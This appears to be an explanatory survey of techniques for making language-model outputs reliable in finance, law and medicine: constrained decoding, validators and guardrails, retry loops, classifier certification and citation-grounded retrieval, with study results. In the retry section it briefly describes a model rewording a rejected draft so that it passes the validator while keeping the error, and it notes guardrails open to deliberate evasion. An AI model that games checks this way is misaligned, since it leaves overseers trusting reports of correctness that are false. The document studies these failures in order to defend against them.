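Dang and colleagues generate several partial outputs in parallel. At each step, their software gives more weight to outputs that masking has made too unlikely and less to those it has made too likely. It then copies high-weight outputs and drops low-weight ones. The result approaches the correct distribution as the number of parallel outputs grows. A small statistical model, trained on the language model's own texts, estimates *h* to reduce the number of parallel outputs needed. With 16 parallel outputs and the largest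 statistical model, 71.6% of function calls were correct, compared with 69.7% under ordinary masking, but generation was ten times slower than without constraints.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) learn the correction in advance. For each grammar, they have the open model Mistral-7B write 1,000 texts without a mask, and they record the automaton's state at each token. They then fit a small model that predicts from the state and the next token whether the text will turn out valid. During generation, its predictions are used to adjust the probabilities of the permitted tokens. The guarantee still holds because the mask stays in place.

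On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, this brought the distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking alone, at nearly the same speed. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking alone came closest on one. Özgü and colleagues measured closeness to the model's own distribution, so their results don't show how many more answers would be right.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that keeps the masking but changes the text before it. The model first writes a draft in free text, which the software places before the constrained output. If the draft ends with "reduce to 1,000 mg", the matching record becomes more probable and the mask removes less probability. The paper measures how much masking changes the model's token probabilities at one step as log(1/*α*), where *α* is the share of probability on permitted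 tokens. This measure is zero when *α* is 1 and grows as *α* falls.

### Valid records with wrong contents

How much masking helps or harms the content depends on the model and the task. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open models on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or turning a request into function calls. Each model did each task once without a mask, once with Outlines and once with XGrammar, for 210 runs in all. The content score compares field values with the expected answers. For function calls, it measures whether the right functions and the required parameters are present.

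| Model (parameters) | Valid, no mask | Valid, either mask | Content score, no mask | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

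The content improved because many of the mistakes were in the format. On the receipt, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98". The mask forced them to write numbers, which were correct. Masking could not help where the schema allowed the wrong output. One task called for a web search and an email, but its schema required only one function call, and the smallest model left out the email with or without a mask. The smaller Llama model made both calls under XGrammar and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." With only 14 tasks, a single failure changes validity by about seven percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

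*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that masking can make the content worse. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters attempted 1,000 short problems, mostly in arithmetic and logic. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were correct. When a mask permitted only an answer field, all outputs were valid but only 11.0% of answers were correct. Outputs that were valid but wrong, which a format check would pass, rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

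Masking reduces the number of correct answers less if a system can use only valid output. Many of the correct answers without a mask were in broken JSON, so the share of answers that were both correct and valid fell only from 12.0% to 11.0% with the mask. For arithmetic, that share rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. The unmasked models may have broken the format by writing out their working, which would also explain why they got more answers right.

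In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt requested the format, 91.5% of the entries had the right details, but when a mask enforced it, only 48.0% did. Every output was valid JSON, so broken JSON cannot explain the difference. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, the duration was the only mistake. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes. The schema accepted any whole number of minutes from 1 upwards, much as a simple schema for a prescription might accept any whole number of milligrams.

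One of the models Ray tested, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the mask, while a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fell from 39.0% to 23.7% accuracy. Ray recommends letting the model reason in free text and imposing the format at the end. In a smaller test with four models, this gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% with a mask from the start.

Some of the harm comes from just asking for a format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic questions. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced the format. Correcting the masking can therefore recover only the smaller part of the loss. Lee and colleagues had more success when they let the model answer freely and then convert its answer.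 This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. In a prescription system, the conversion can also change a number, so the dose in the record needs checking against the free-text answer.

The names of the fields also affect the values, because the model predicts each value from text that includes the field's name. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested seven open models on mathematics problems, changing the name of one field from "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the long name raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3% to 89.1% and lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5% to 48.5%. When the prompt used the long name as well, the Llama model's accuracy was 68.5%.

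On the harder Math500 set, most effects were too small to distinguish from chance, but the accuracy of one model trained for reasoning fell from 41.8% to 24.0%. A hospital that renames `daily_dose_mg` should therefore repeat its accuracy tests, even if nothing else in the schema changes.

### Commercial models and large schemas

Newer commercial models seem to lose little or nothing when the format is JSON. Lee and colleagues tested three of the providers' smaller, cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. All three did slightly better on average with a JSON mask than in free text. GPT-5.4 nano failed badly with a mask for XML, an older format, and its accuracy in mathematics dropped by 59 points. It filled answer fields with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think its training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

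Masking also tends to help when the task is mainly to copy information into fields. *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of auction catalogues, reports a small gain in accuracy for most models, though InternVL3.5 did slightly better without a mask. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports results on 100 tasks that each came with a schema. Every model tested gave the most exactly correct answers with a mask built from that schema, fewer with a general JSON mask, and the fewest with no mask.

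Large schemas cause more failures. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents, using schemas with 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 outputs were valid (51%). With the providers' structured output modes, only 77 were valid (37%). No model produced valid output either way for the largest schema, which was for US companies' financial reports.

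Most of the net loss of 30 valid outputs came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected in structured mode, reducing its valid outputs from 26 to none. In that mode, the two Claude models produced valid output only for sports results. Where the OpenAI and Google services accepted a schema, structured mode often helped. The table gives the share of correct fields for two types of document, counting every field of an invalid output as wrong.

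| Model | Credit agreements, prompt | Credit agreements, structured | Research papers, prompt | Research papers, structured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 83.8% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 88.5% | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 6.2% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 70.0% | 0% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 49.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |

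The Claude models scored zero on credit agreements in the prompt test because Anthropic's service did not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. GPT-5's drop from 113 correct fields to 91 on the same agreements is harder to explain. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to a complex grammar may leave the model less capacity for the document, but they did not test this, and they used only ten agreements.

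Some of these failures may already be out of date, because Anthropic extended its structured outputs to more complex schemas in February 2026, the month *ExtractBench* appeared. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), followed in July with newer models. It does not show how masking affects the strongest of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because they were run as coding agents and received the schema in their prompt and working folder. A bank that needs hundreds of fields should test its own schema with its provider before relying on the structured mode, and may have to split the schema into parts.

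### A list of permitted doses

The examplin schema lists only four doses, so the mask prevents the model from writing 20,000, and an order with that extra zero cannot reach the pharmacy. But 2,000 is on the list, so the mask permits it even for the patient whose kidney result limits her to 1,000.

The developer can shorten the list of allowed doses for each patient. Before generation, ordinary code looks up the patient's kidney function *k*, finds that it is below the threshold *T* and supplies a schema that permits only 500 and 1,000. The dose limit is then part of the format, and the mask enforces it as strictly as the closing brace. The guarantee still depends on *k* being correct and current.

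A shorter list can also hide a conflict between the model's most likely output and the rule. Suppose the patient asks for her usual dose of 2,000, and the model gives 2,000 a probability of 97%, 1,000 a probability of 2% and 500 a probability of 1%. The mask removes 2,000, and renormalization raises the probability of 1,000 to 67%. The pharmacy may then receive a valid record for half her usual dose, which no clinician has chosen, while the message to her still reads "two tablets, morning and evening". With the longer list, the model would almost certainly have written 2,000, and a check on the finished record could have blocked it and alerted a pharmacist.

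A developer who shortens the list should therefore add a value such as `refer`, so that the model can hand the case over without naming a dose, though it may not choose that value. If the software exposes token probabilities, the system can also record *α*, the share of probability that fell on permitted tokens. In this case *α* would be 3%, low enough to send the request to a pharmacist whatever dose the record contains.

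## Checking the finished output

A mask can control every field of the examplin record, but a permitted value may still be wrong, and the message to the patient is free text. Validators can check the values and the message once the output is finished. Some validators are ordinary code, so their author can state exactly what they test. Others are trained models, whose owners can only measure how often they are right.

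### What a pass establishes

| Validator | Example | A pass establishes | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | An account number has eight digits | The text has that shape | Whether the account exists |
| Range check | An interest rate lies between 0% and 30% | The number lies in the range | Whether it is this client's rate |
| Checksum | The last digit of a card number fits the others | No single digit is mistyped | Whether it is this customer's card |
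| Lookup in a trusted list | A drug is in the hospital's formulary | The name is on the list | Whether it is the drug prescribed |
| Classifier | A model scores advice for unsuitability | The score was below a threshold | Whether the advice is suitable |
| LLM judge | A second model compares the message with the record | The second model found no conflict | Whether there is one |

The first four checks are deterministic, meaning the same text and the same list always give the same result. Their guarantees are narrow. For example, the checksum on payment cards catches any single wrong digit in a genuine number, but a number that a language model makes up at random has a one in ten chance of passing.

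A classifier learns from labelled examples and produces a score, which the developer compares with a threshold. An LLM judge follows written instructions instead. Both can assess meaning, including whether a source supports an answer.

Drug companies can use a lookup to check for invented drug names, one of their most serious risks. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) had a language model translate Japanese reports of suspected side effects from the drug company GSK's database into English. Experts who reviewed 210 translations found errors in drug names in 59% of them. Newer models probably translate better, but an invented drug name could still set off a false safety alarm.

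The guardrail searches the original and the translation for names in a drug dictionary, treats brand and generic names as equivalent, and flags any drug that appears in only one of the two texts. In a random sample of 20 reports, it flagged every drug name that the reviewers had marked as invented. The sample is small, but the search is guaranteed to find any name that is in the dictionary and correctly spelled.

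Misspellings get through when the correct spelling also appears elsewhere in the translation. An added name that is missing from the dictionary would also pass, as would a translation that mentions the right two drugs but links the reaction to the wrong one. The method was also less useful for checking side effects. Even human translations left many terms unmatched, perhaps because the names of side effects contain so many ordinary words.

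Hakim and colleagues also tried to highlight doubtful passages using the translation model's uncertainty, calculated from its token probabilities. More accurate translations tended to have *higher* uncertainty, possibly because the model was overconfident where it was wrong.

The same team does not seem to have followed up with a larger test of these guardrails. A later systematic review, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, places the work among six studies of support systems. These studies often explore how to fit language models into a safer workflow rather than how well the models do on one task. The review describes narrow jobs, such as screening labels for errors, as more practical in the near term than autonomous reasoning about drug safety.

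### Rejections and retries

Suppose a bank's assistant writes 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong. A validator catches 90% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the good ones. It stops 180 wrong outputs and lets 20 through. It also rejects 490 good outputs, so only 180 of its 670 rejections (27%) are correct.

Sending 670 cases to staff is expensive, so many systems ask the model for a new draft and repeat until one passes. This works well on easy questions. On a hard question that the model gets wrong 60% of the time, each draft has a 6% chance of being wrong and passing (0.6 × 0.1) and a 38% chance of being right and passing (0.4 × 0.95). The share of wrong answers among those delivered is

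0.06 / (0.06 + 0.38) ≈ 14%

compared with 0.2% in the first example. The validator is the same, but far more of the drafts it sees are wrong.

Retrying increases the number of answers the bank delivers, while the share that are wrong stays at 14%. If staff took over after the first rejection, 100 hard questions would produce six wrong answers and 56 referrals. With unlimited retries, the same questions produce 14 wrong answers and no referrals.

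An average error rate can hide such questions. The 2% error rate in the first example could come from 9,700 easy requests, of which the model gets 0.2% wrong, and 300 hard requests, of which it gets 60% wrong. Checking each output once still lets about 20 wrong outputs through, but retrying until an output passes lets 43 through.

Rejections help identify the hard requests. In this mixture, 3% of all requests are hard, compared with 25% of those rejected once and 78% of those rejected twice, if the validator's mistakes on successive drafts are independent. A bank could allow one retry and send the request to a person after a second rejection. It should be more cautious if it gives the model the reason for each rejection, because the model may then remove the wording that triggered the validator but keep the mistake.

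eBay has published figures from a system that scores and regenerates drafts. When a buyer asks a bank to reverse a card payment, the system writes a summary of the evidence for the seller's side. Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration*, describe how it generates several drafts in parallel and runs checks for personal data, unacceptable content, format and dispute rules. Each check *j* gives a draft *y* a mark *g<sub>j</sub>*(*y*) between 0 and 1 and has a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*. The compliance score is the weighted average:

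*C*(*y*) = Σ *w<sub>j</sub>* *g<sub>j</sub>*(*y*) / Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*

The system stops when a draft reaches a set threshold. A typical run makes five attempts within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance.

An average lets good marks make up for a serious failure. With ten equally weighted checks, a draft that reveals a customer's account number and passes everything else scores 90%. A rule that must never be broken therefore needs its own check that can block the draft. It is also unclear what happens to drafts with low scores. According to the system's description, drafts below the threshold go to a person, but the published pseudocode returns the best draft when time runs out, whatever its score.

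eBay won 45.7% of 659 disputes with the new system and 34.6% of 1,548 without it. Sundar and Morabia caution that nobody assigned the disputes at random and that the mix of cases may differ. Their own counts suggest that the mix explains most of the gap. Fraud disputes, which eBay wins about half the time, made up 76% of the first group and 46% of the second. If the comparison group had had the same mix as the new system's cases, its win rate would have been about 43%, which leaves a difference of three percentage points.

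*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) tests five rule-based checks on clinical answers. The checks cover format, completeness, tool use, limits on what the assistant may decide, and consistency when the case is reworded. If an answer fails, the system asks the model to repair it. A hospital has to decide what happens when retries fail. In the study, an answer that still fails goes either to a clinician or, in the version without a handoff, to the user.

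With the handoff, at most 6% of the outputs that reached users broke a rule, whichever of the five models wrote them. Without it, the rate was at most 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 44% to 50% for Qwen 2.5 7B, even in its best configuration. Qwen often produced malformed records, which the repair step could not work with, and fewer than 10% of Qwen's repairs succeeded. The handoff made Qwen look safe mainly by withholding more than half of its outputs.

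With the handoff on, no output that reached a user broke a rule in a larger test of Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios based on hospital records. An emergency physician who did not know the verdicts then reviewed 30 of the answers that had passed and rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically. The errors included a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the rate is only a rough estimate (95% interval 7% to 34%), but all the errors were in clinical reasoning, which none of the five checks examines.

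### Learned guardrails on sector rules

Developers use learned guardrails for requirements that code cannot express. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 such guardrails on rules from eight fields, including finance and law. The rules came from sources such as financial regulators' reports and bar associations' guidance. For each rule, language models wrote texts that broke it and similar texts that complied.

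The main measure is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The table shows seven of the guardrails. The share of permitted texts that each one blocked is not in the paper, but it can be calculated from F1 and recall if half of the texts broke a rule.

| Guardrail | Finance: F1 | Violations caught | Permitted texts blocked | Law: F1 | Violations caught | Permitted texts blocked |
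|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90.4 | 86% | 4% | 80.2 | 74% | 11% |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 77% | 1% | 76.4 | 64% | 3% |
| LLM Guard with GPT-4o | 85.9 | 76% | 0.4% | 71.0 | 56% | 1% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 64.6 | 83% | 74% | 62.2 | 87% | 92% |
| Bedrock Guardrail | 64.1 | 53% | 12% | 46.0 | 33% | 11% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 58.5 | 61% | 47% | 56.6 | 66% | 67% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.3% | 0% |

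LlamaGuard 2 caught the most violations of the legal rules, but only by blocking nearly everything. Azure's service did the opposite. Granite Guardian's finance results are close to those of the validator in the worked example, and they depend on the base rate in the same way. About 95% of its rejections on the test set were correct, but that would fall to about 29% if only 2% of a bank's real outputs broke a rule.

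These tests mostly cover misuse, such as fraud, insider trading and forged evidence. They do not show whether a guardrail can detect advice that is unsuitable for a particular client. All 19 guardrails remained vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

Guardrails trained for a sector do better on that sector's tests. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on questions built around technical terms from finance, medicine and law. Its F1 for judging answers was 96.7 in finance, 92.4 in law and 86.2 in medicine, while WildGuard scored 82.4, 83.1 and 62.8. OpenAI's moderation service scored between 0 and 2. Bank employees checked the labels for the financial questions, but no outside specialist checked those for medicine or law.

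*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Chinese financial regulation. Its 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 85.4 on answers, compared with 64.1 for the general-purpose GPT-5.1. Another guardrail, Qwen3Guard, scored 73.5 or 19.4 depending on its setting for controversial content. Both specialised models have an advantage in these comparisons because the process that produced their training data also produced the test questions.

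Rules written by individual firms are a harder test. Dou and colleagues collected ten institutional policy documents that the model had not seen, and experts wrote 100 questions that violated them. The model's F1 score rose from 68.4 to 93.6 after extra training on the documents. Because every question was a violation, these scores mean the model caught 52 of them before the training and 88 after. A guard that blocked everything would have scored 100, so the test does not measure false rejections.

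In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg found that open-source guardrails missed most of the financial content risks in their tests. Some newer guardrails accept a written policy along with the text they check. In *SafePyramid* (2026), these guardrails were competitive only on the simplest level of the test, and their performance collapsed when the rules depended on one another.

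A guardrail may also give the right verdict without applying the rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gives the example of a firm that kept data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90. The study replaced rules with versions that would allow the same conduct. One guardrail cited the right clause but barely changed its verdicts after the swap. A bank can run this test by reversing a rule, rerunning the same cases and counting how many verdicts change.

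### Why similar validators miss the same cases

Adding a second validator seems an obvious remedy. If two validators each miss 10% of wrong outputs, and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. Of the 200 wrong outputs in the worked example, two would then pass instead of 20. But if both miss the same 20, the second validator adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

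*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 5.5%, and 11 wrong outputs pass. The second validator also rejects some good outputs. If its false rejections are independent of the first validator's, the number of good outputs rejected rises from 490 to about 956.

Learned validators often fail for the same reasons. They may be built on the same base model or trained on labels from the same large model. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, and two guardrails that recognize only the everyday meaning will both pass a request for ways to hide one. The problem can be worst when a model judges its own answer, because the error that produced the wrong answer also leads the model to rate it as correct.

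There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in regulated sectors. Dou and colleagues show two violations that three models from Alibaba's Qwen family all missed, although one was a dedicated guardrail and another had about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. In one case, an assistant had endorsed skipping an approval step to obtain clients' credit records. Dou and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't be used to estimate frequency. The researchers' own model caught both violations even though it was built on the smallest of the three, which suggests that two validators with a common origin can reach different verdicts if they are trained differently.

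Choi and colleagues labelled their data with three models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, to reduce the risk that all three would misunderstand the same technical term. They kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category.

A firm can measure how often two validators miss the same errors by running both on the same set of known wrong outputs and counting those that both accept. Multiplying their separate miss rates is not a substitute. Validators that work in different ways are more likely to miss different errors. Code that recalculates the total in a loan offer can catch an arithmetic error that two language models missed, while a model may detect that the rate promised in the accompanying letter is not in the offer.

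### What a proof about a classifier covers

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of learned guardrails. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) covers classifiers that work in two stages. A language model turns a text into a list of numbers *x*. A final layer then computes the weighted sum *z* = *w* · *x* + *b* and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with a function *σ* that always rises with *z*. The guardrail blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold *τ*.

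The proof concerns a box in the space of these lists, in which each number *x<sub>i</sub>* lies between a lower limit *l<sub>i</sub>* and an upper limit *u<sub>i</sub>*. The lowest possible sum takes the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative:

*z*<sub>min</sub> = Σ min(*w<sub>i</sub>l<sub>i</sub>*, *w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>*) + *b*

If *σ*(*z*<sub>min</sub>) is above *τ*, the classifier blocks every point in the box. For example, suppose the classifier takes two numbers with weights 2 and −1, and that *b* = 0 and *τ* = 0.5. If the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, the lowest sum is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73 and certifies the whole box. If the second number can be as high as 3, the lowest sum is −1, the score is 0.27 and the proof fails.

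Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers and drew boxes around the points that each one assigned to 10,000 toxic statements. They tried one large box and several smaller ones, but could not certify any configuration for any classifier. This included the classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, which had caught all 100 toxic statements in an ordinary test.

A failed box contains at least one point that the classifier would let through, but there may be no text that produces that point, and the method cannot convert a point back into words. However, the classifier did miss some of the toxic statements used to draw the boxes, giving them scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A single such statement makes its box fail, so running the classifier on the statements would have revealed the problem.

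A second method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the toxic points and calculates how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. This share was 90% for the classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, an older language model. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the BERT classifier then also blocked 59 of 100 harmless texts in the ordinary test. The percentages describe the fitted distributions, and the texts a service receives may be distributed quite differently.

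Even a successful proof would cover only the final layer, so it would not show that the first stage places every harmful text inside a certified box. When Kezins and colleagues drew a single box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 toxic statements, it contained only 23 of 100 new ones. What counts as harm also depends on the examples, so boxes drawn around toxic statements provide no guarantee about unsuitable investments or wrong doses. A bank could draw boxes around examples of misleading advertisements, but a new advertisement that misleads in a different way might fall outside all of them.

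## Tying answers to retrieved sources

An LLM judge can notice that the message to the examplin patient contradicts her pharmacy record, but that does not help if the message and the record both rest on an out-of-date dosing sheet. Retrieval grounding usually means retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software can look up each source an answer cites and confirm that it exists, but deciding whether the source supports the answer is much harder.

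### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the patient asks whether she can stay on 2,000 mg a day. A typical system answers in five steps.

1. **Splitting.** Before any question arrives, software cuts the hospital's documents into passages. If a cut separates the dosing table from the footnote that halves the dose for poor kidney function, no passage contains the whole rule. If nobody loaded the dosing sheet, no later step can find it.
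2. **Search.** An embedding model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software fetches the passages closest to the question, but a similar text can be irrelevant. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe a query about whether poison ivy is contagious that brought up passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.
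3. **Ranking.** The software orders the passages and puts the top few into the prompt. Last year's dosing sheet may rank above this year's, because the two are nearly identical. In the same way, a repealed law, a guideline for children or a judgment from another state can displace the right source.
4. **Answering with citations.** The model writes the answer and attaches a source to each claim. The source may be real and still not support the claim. In another case from Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used this dose but had not addressed its safety.
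5. **Support check.** A validator compares each claim with the cited passage. It can misjudge the match, and it cannot notice a missing warning if it receives only the passages that the model chose to cite.

### What a lookup can establish

| Question about a citation | How a system answers it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | Look up its identifier in a trusted index | Documents missing from the index |
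| Does the quotation match? | Search the document for the quoted words | Whether the next sentence changes their meaning |
| Is this version current? | Compare dates and status in the index | Changes not yet entered |
| Does it apply to this place or patient group? | Compare labels, if the documents have them | Exceptions in the text |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Ask a model or a person | The answer is an estimate |
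| Is anything relevant missing? | Have experts list what a sample of answers needed | Every answer outside the sample |

The first four checks are exact only relative to the index and its labels. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in excerpts from US legal briefs. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, after searching elsewhere for many of the rest. CourtListener also doesn't record whether a judgment is still good law, so a firm that relies on it alone cannot run the currency check.

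A developer can prevent many errors caused by using documents from the wrong period by recording when each document was in force and searching only those in force on the relevant date. That date is today for a dosing question, but it may be the day the parties signed for a dispute over an old contract.

### Legal research tools

By early 2024, the two companies that dominate US legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, were advertising RAG as a remedy for invented cases. That spring, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of the companies' products for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not select the ones the products got wrong. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals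 and answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, which explains why it often failed to give a complete answer. Nearly half of the complete answers it did give were hallucinations.

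LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that had not been overruled. But the answer relied on that judgment's description of *Casey*, an older case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Checking that the cited case was real and had not been overruled would not have caught the error.

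Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to overruled cases but left the sentences in place. If so, the check for overruled cases made the error harder to notice.

Independent tests have not kept pace with changes to these products since 2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers only particular tools and tasks at one point in time. The best-known successor, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), compared ChatGPT and three specialised products with lawyers on 200 US research questions. Alexi, one of the specialised products, scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to a press release on Business Wire. LawNext (2025) adds that products sometimes reported that they could not find the documents they needed.

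The four products in the Vals study did not include Westlaw or Lexis. The published scores may also be too favorable, because at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, as Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports. Lawyers still get into trouble when they use the established tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted copying propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

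Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that combined two search methods with four language models. The systems answered 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a national civil code, and an automated pipeline compared each claim with the evidence. The best system, which paired GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its civil code answers. Replacing the keyword search with an embedding model raised the GDPR figure to 36.2%. The weakest systems, built on a small Llama model, made unsupported claims in nearly half of their answers.

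A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, on which the GPT-5 system with keyword search did worse, at 22.5% for GDPR and 33.8% for the civil code. Many of these questions contained a false premise. A false-premise question from the original set, for example, asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. A search for such a question returns real passages about assessments, and the model may base its answer on them without correcting the user.

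### Clinical questions

Kim and colleagues examined how a medical question-answering system retrieved and used evidence. For 200 questions, they listed 1,924 facts that an adequate answer must contain. Eighteen medical experts checked which of these facts appeared in the retrieved passages and in the answers. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions none of the 16 was. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts, and those GPT-4o cited covered 30.6%. GPT-4o's answers were factual 68% of the time without retrieval and 62% with it.

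Stronger models benefited less from retrieval, and the same kind of retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on medical question sets and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. Kim and colleagues improved the pipeline by having the model reason about the case before searching and by filtering out irrelevant passages. These changes recovered most of GPT-5.4's lost accuracy, but it still did no better than without retrieval. The reasoning step could also misdirect the search. In one case the model's first hypothesis was a parvovirus infection, so the search never found evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

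These tests mostly cover established medicine, which GPT-5.4 has largely learned in training. It cannot have learned a patient's latest kidney result or a hospital's new dosing sheet, so a prescribing system needs retrieval even if retrieval lowers its exam scores. A hospital should compare its system with and without retrieval on its own questions, and repeat the comparison when it changes the model, the search method or the documents.

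Developers can also require a word-for-word quotation for each claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and 222 questions answerable from those guidelines. Software checked whether each quotation matched its source, allowing small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim. The last column of the table also includes claims for which a further search of the same sections found the missing evidence.

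| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by quotations | Fully supported after further search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly but often added details that its quotations did not contain. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation recommended the aspirin without saying when to start. Most of these details appeared elsewhere in the sections it had read. More serious errors were rarer. Of its 645 claims with matching quotations, 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline did, and nine extended one to a wider group of patients. Telling the models to quote support for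 every point helped most of them, but some details still had no supporting quotation.

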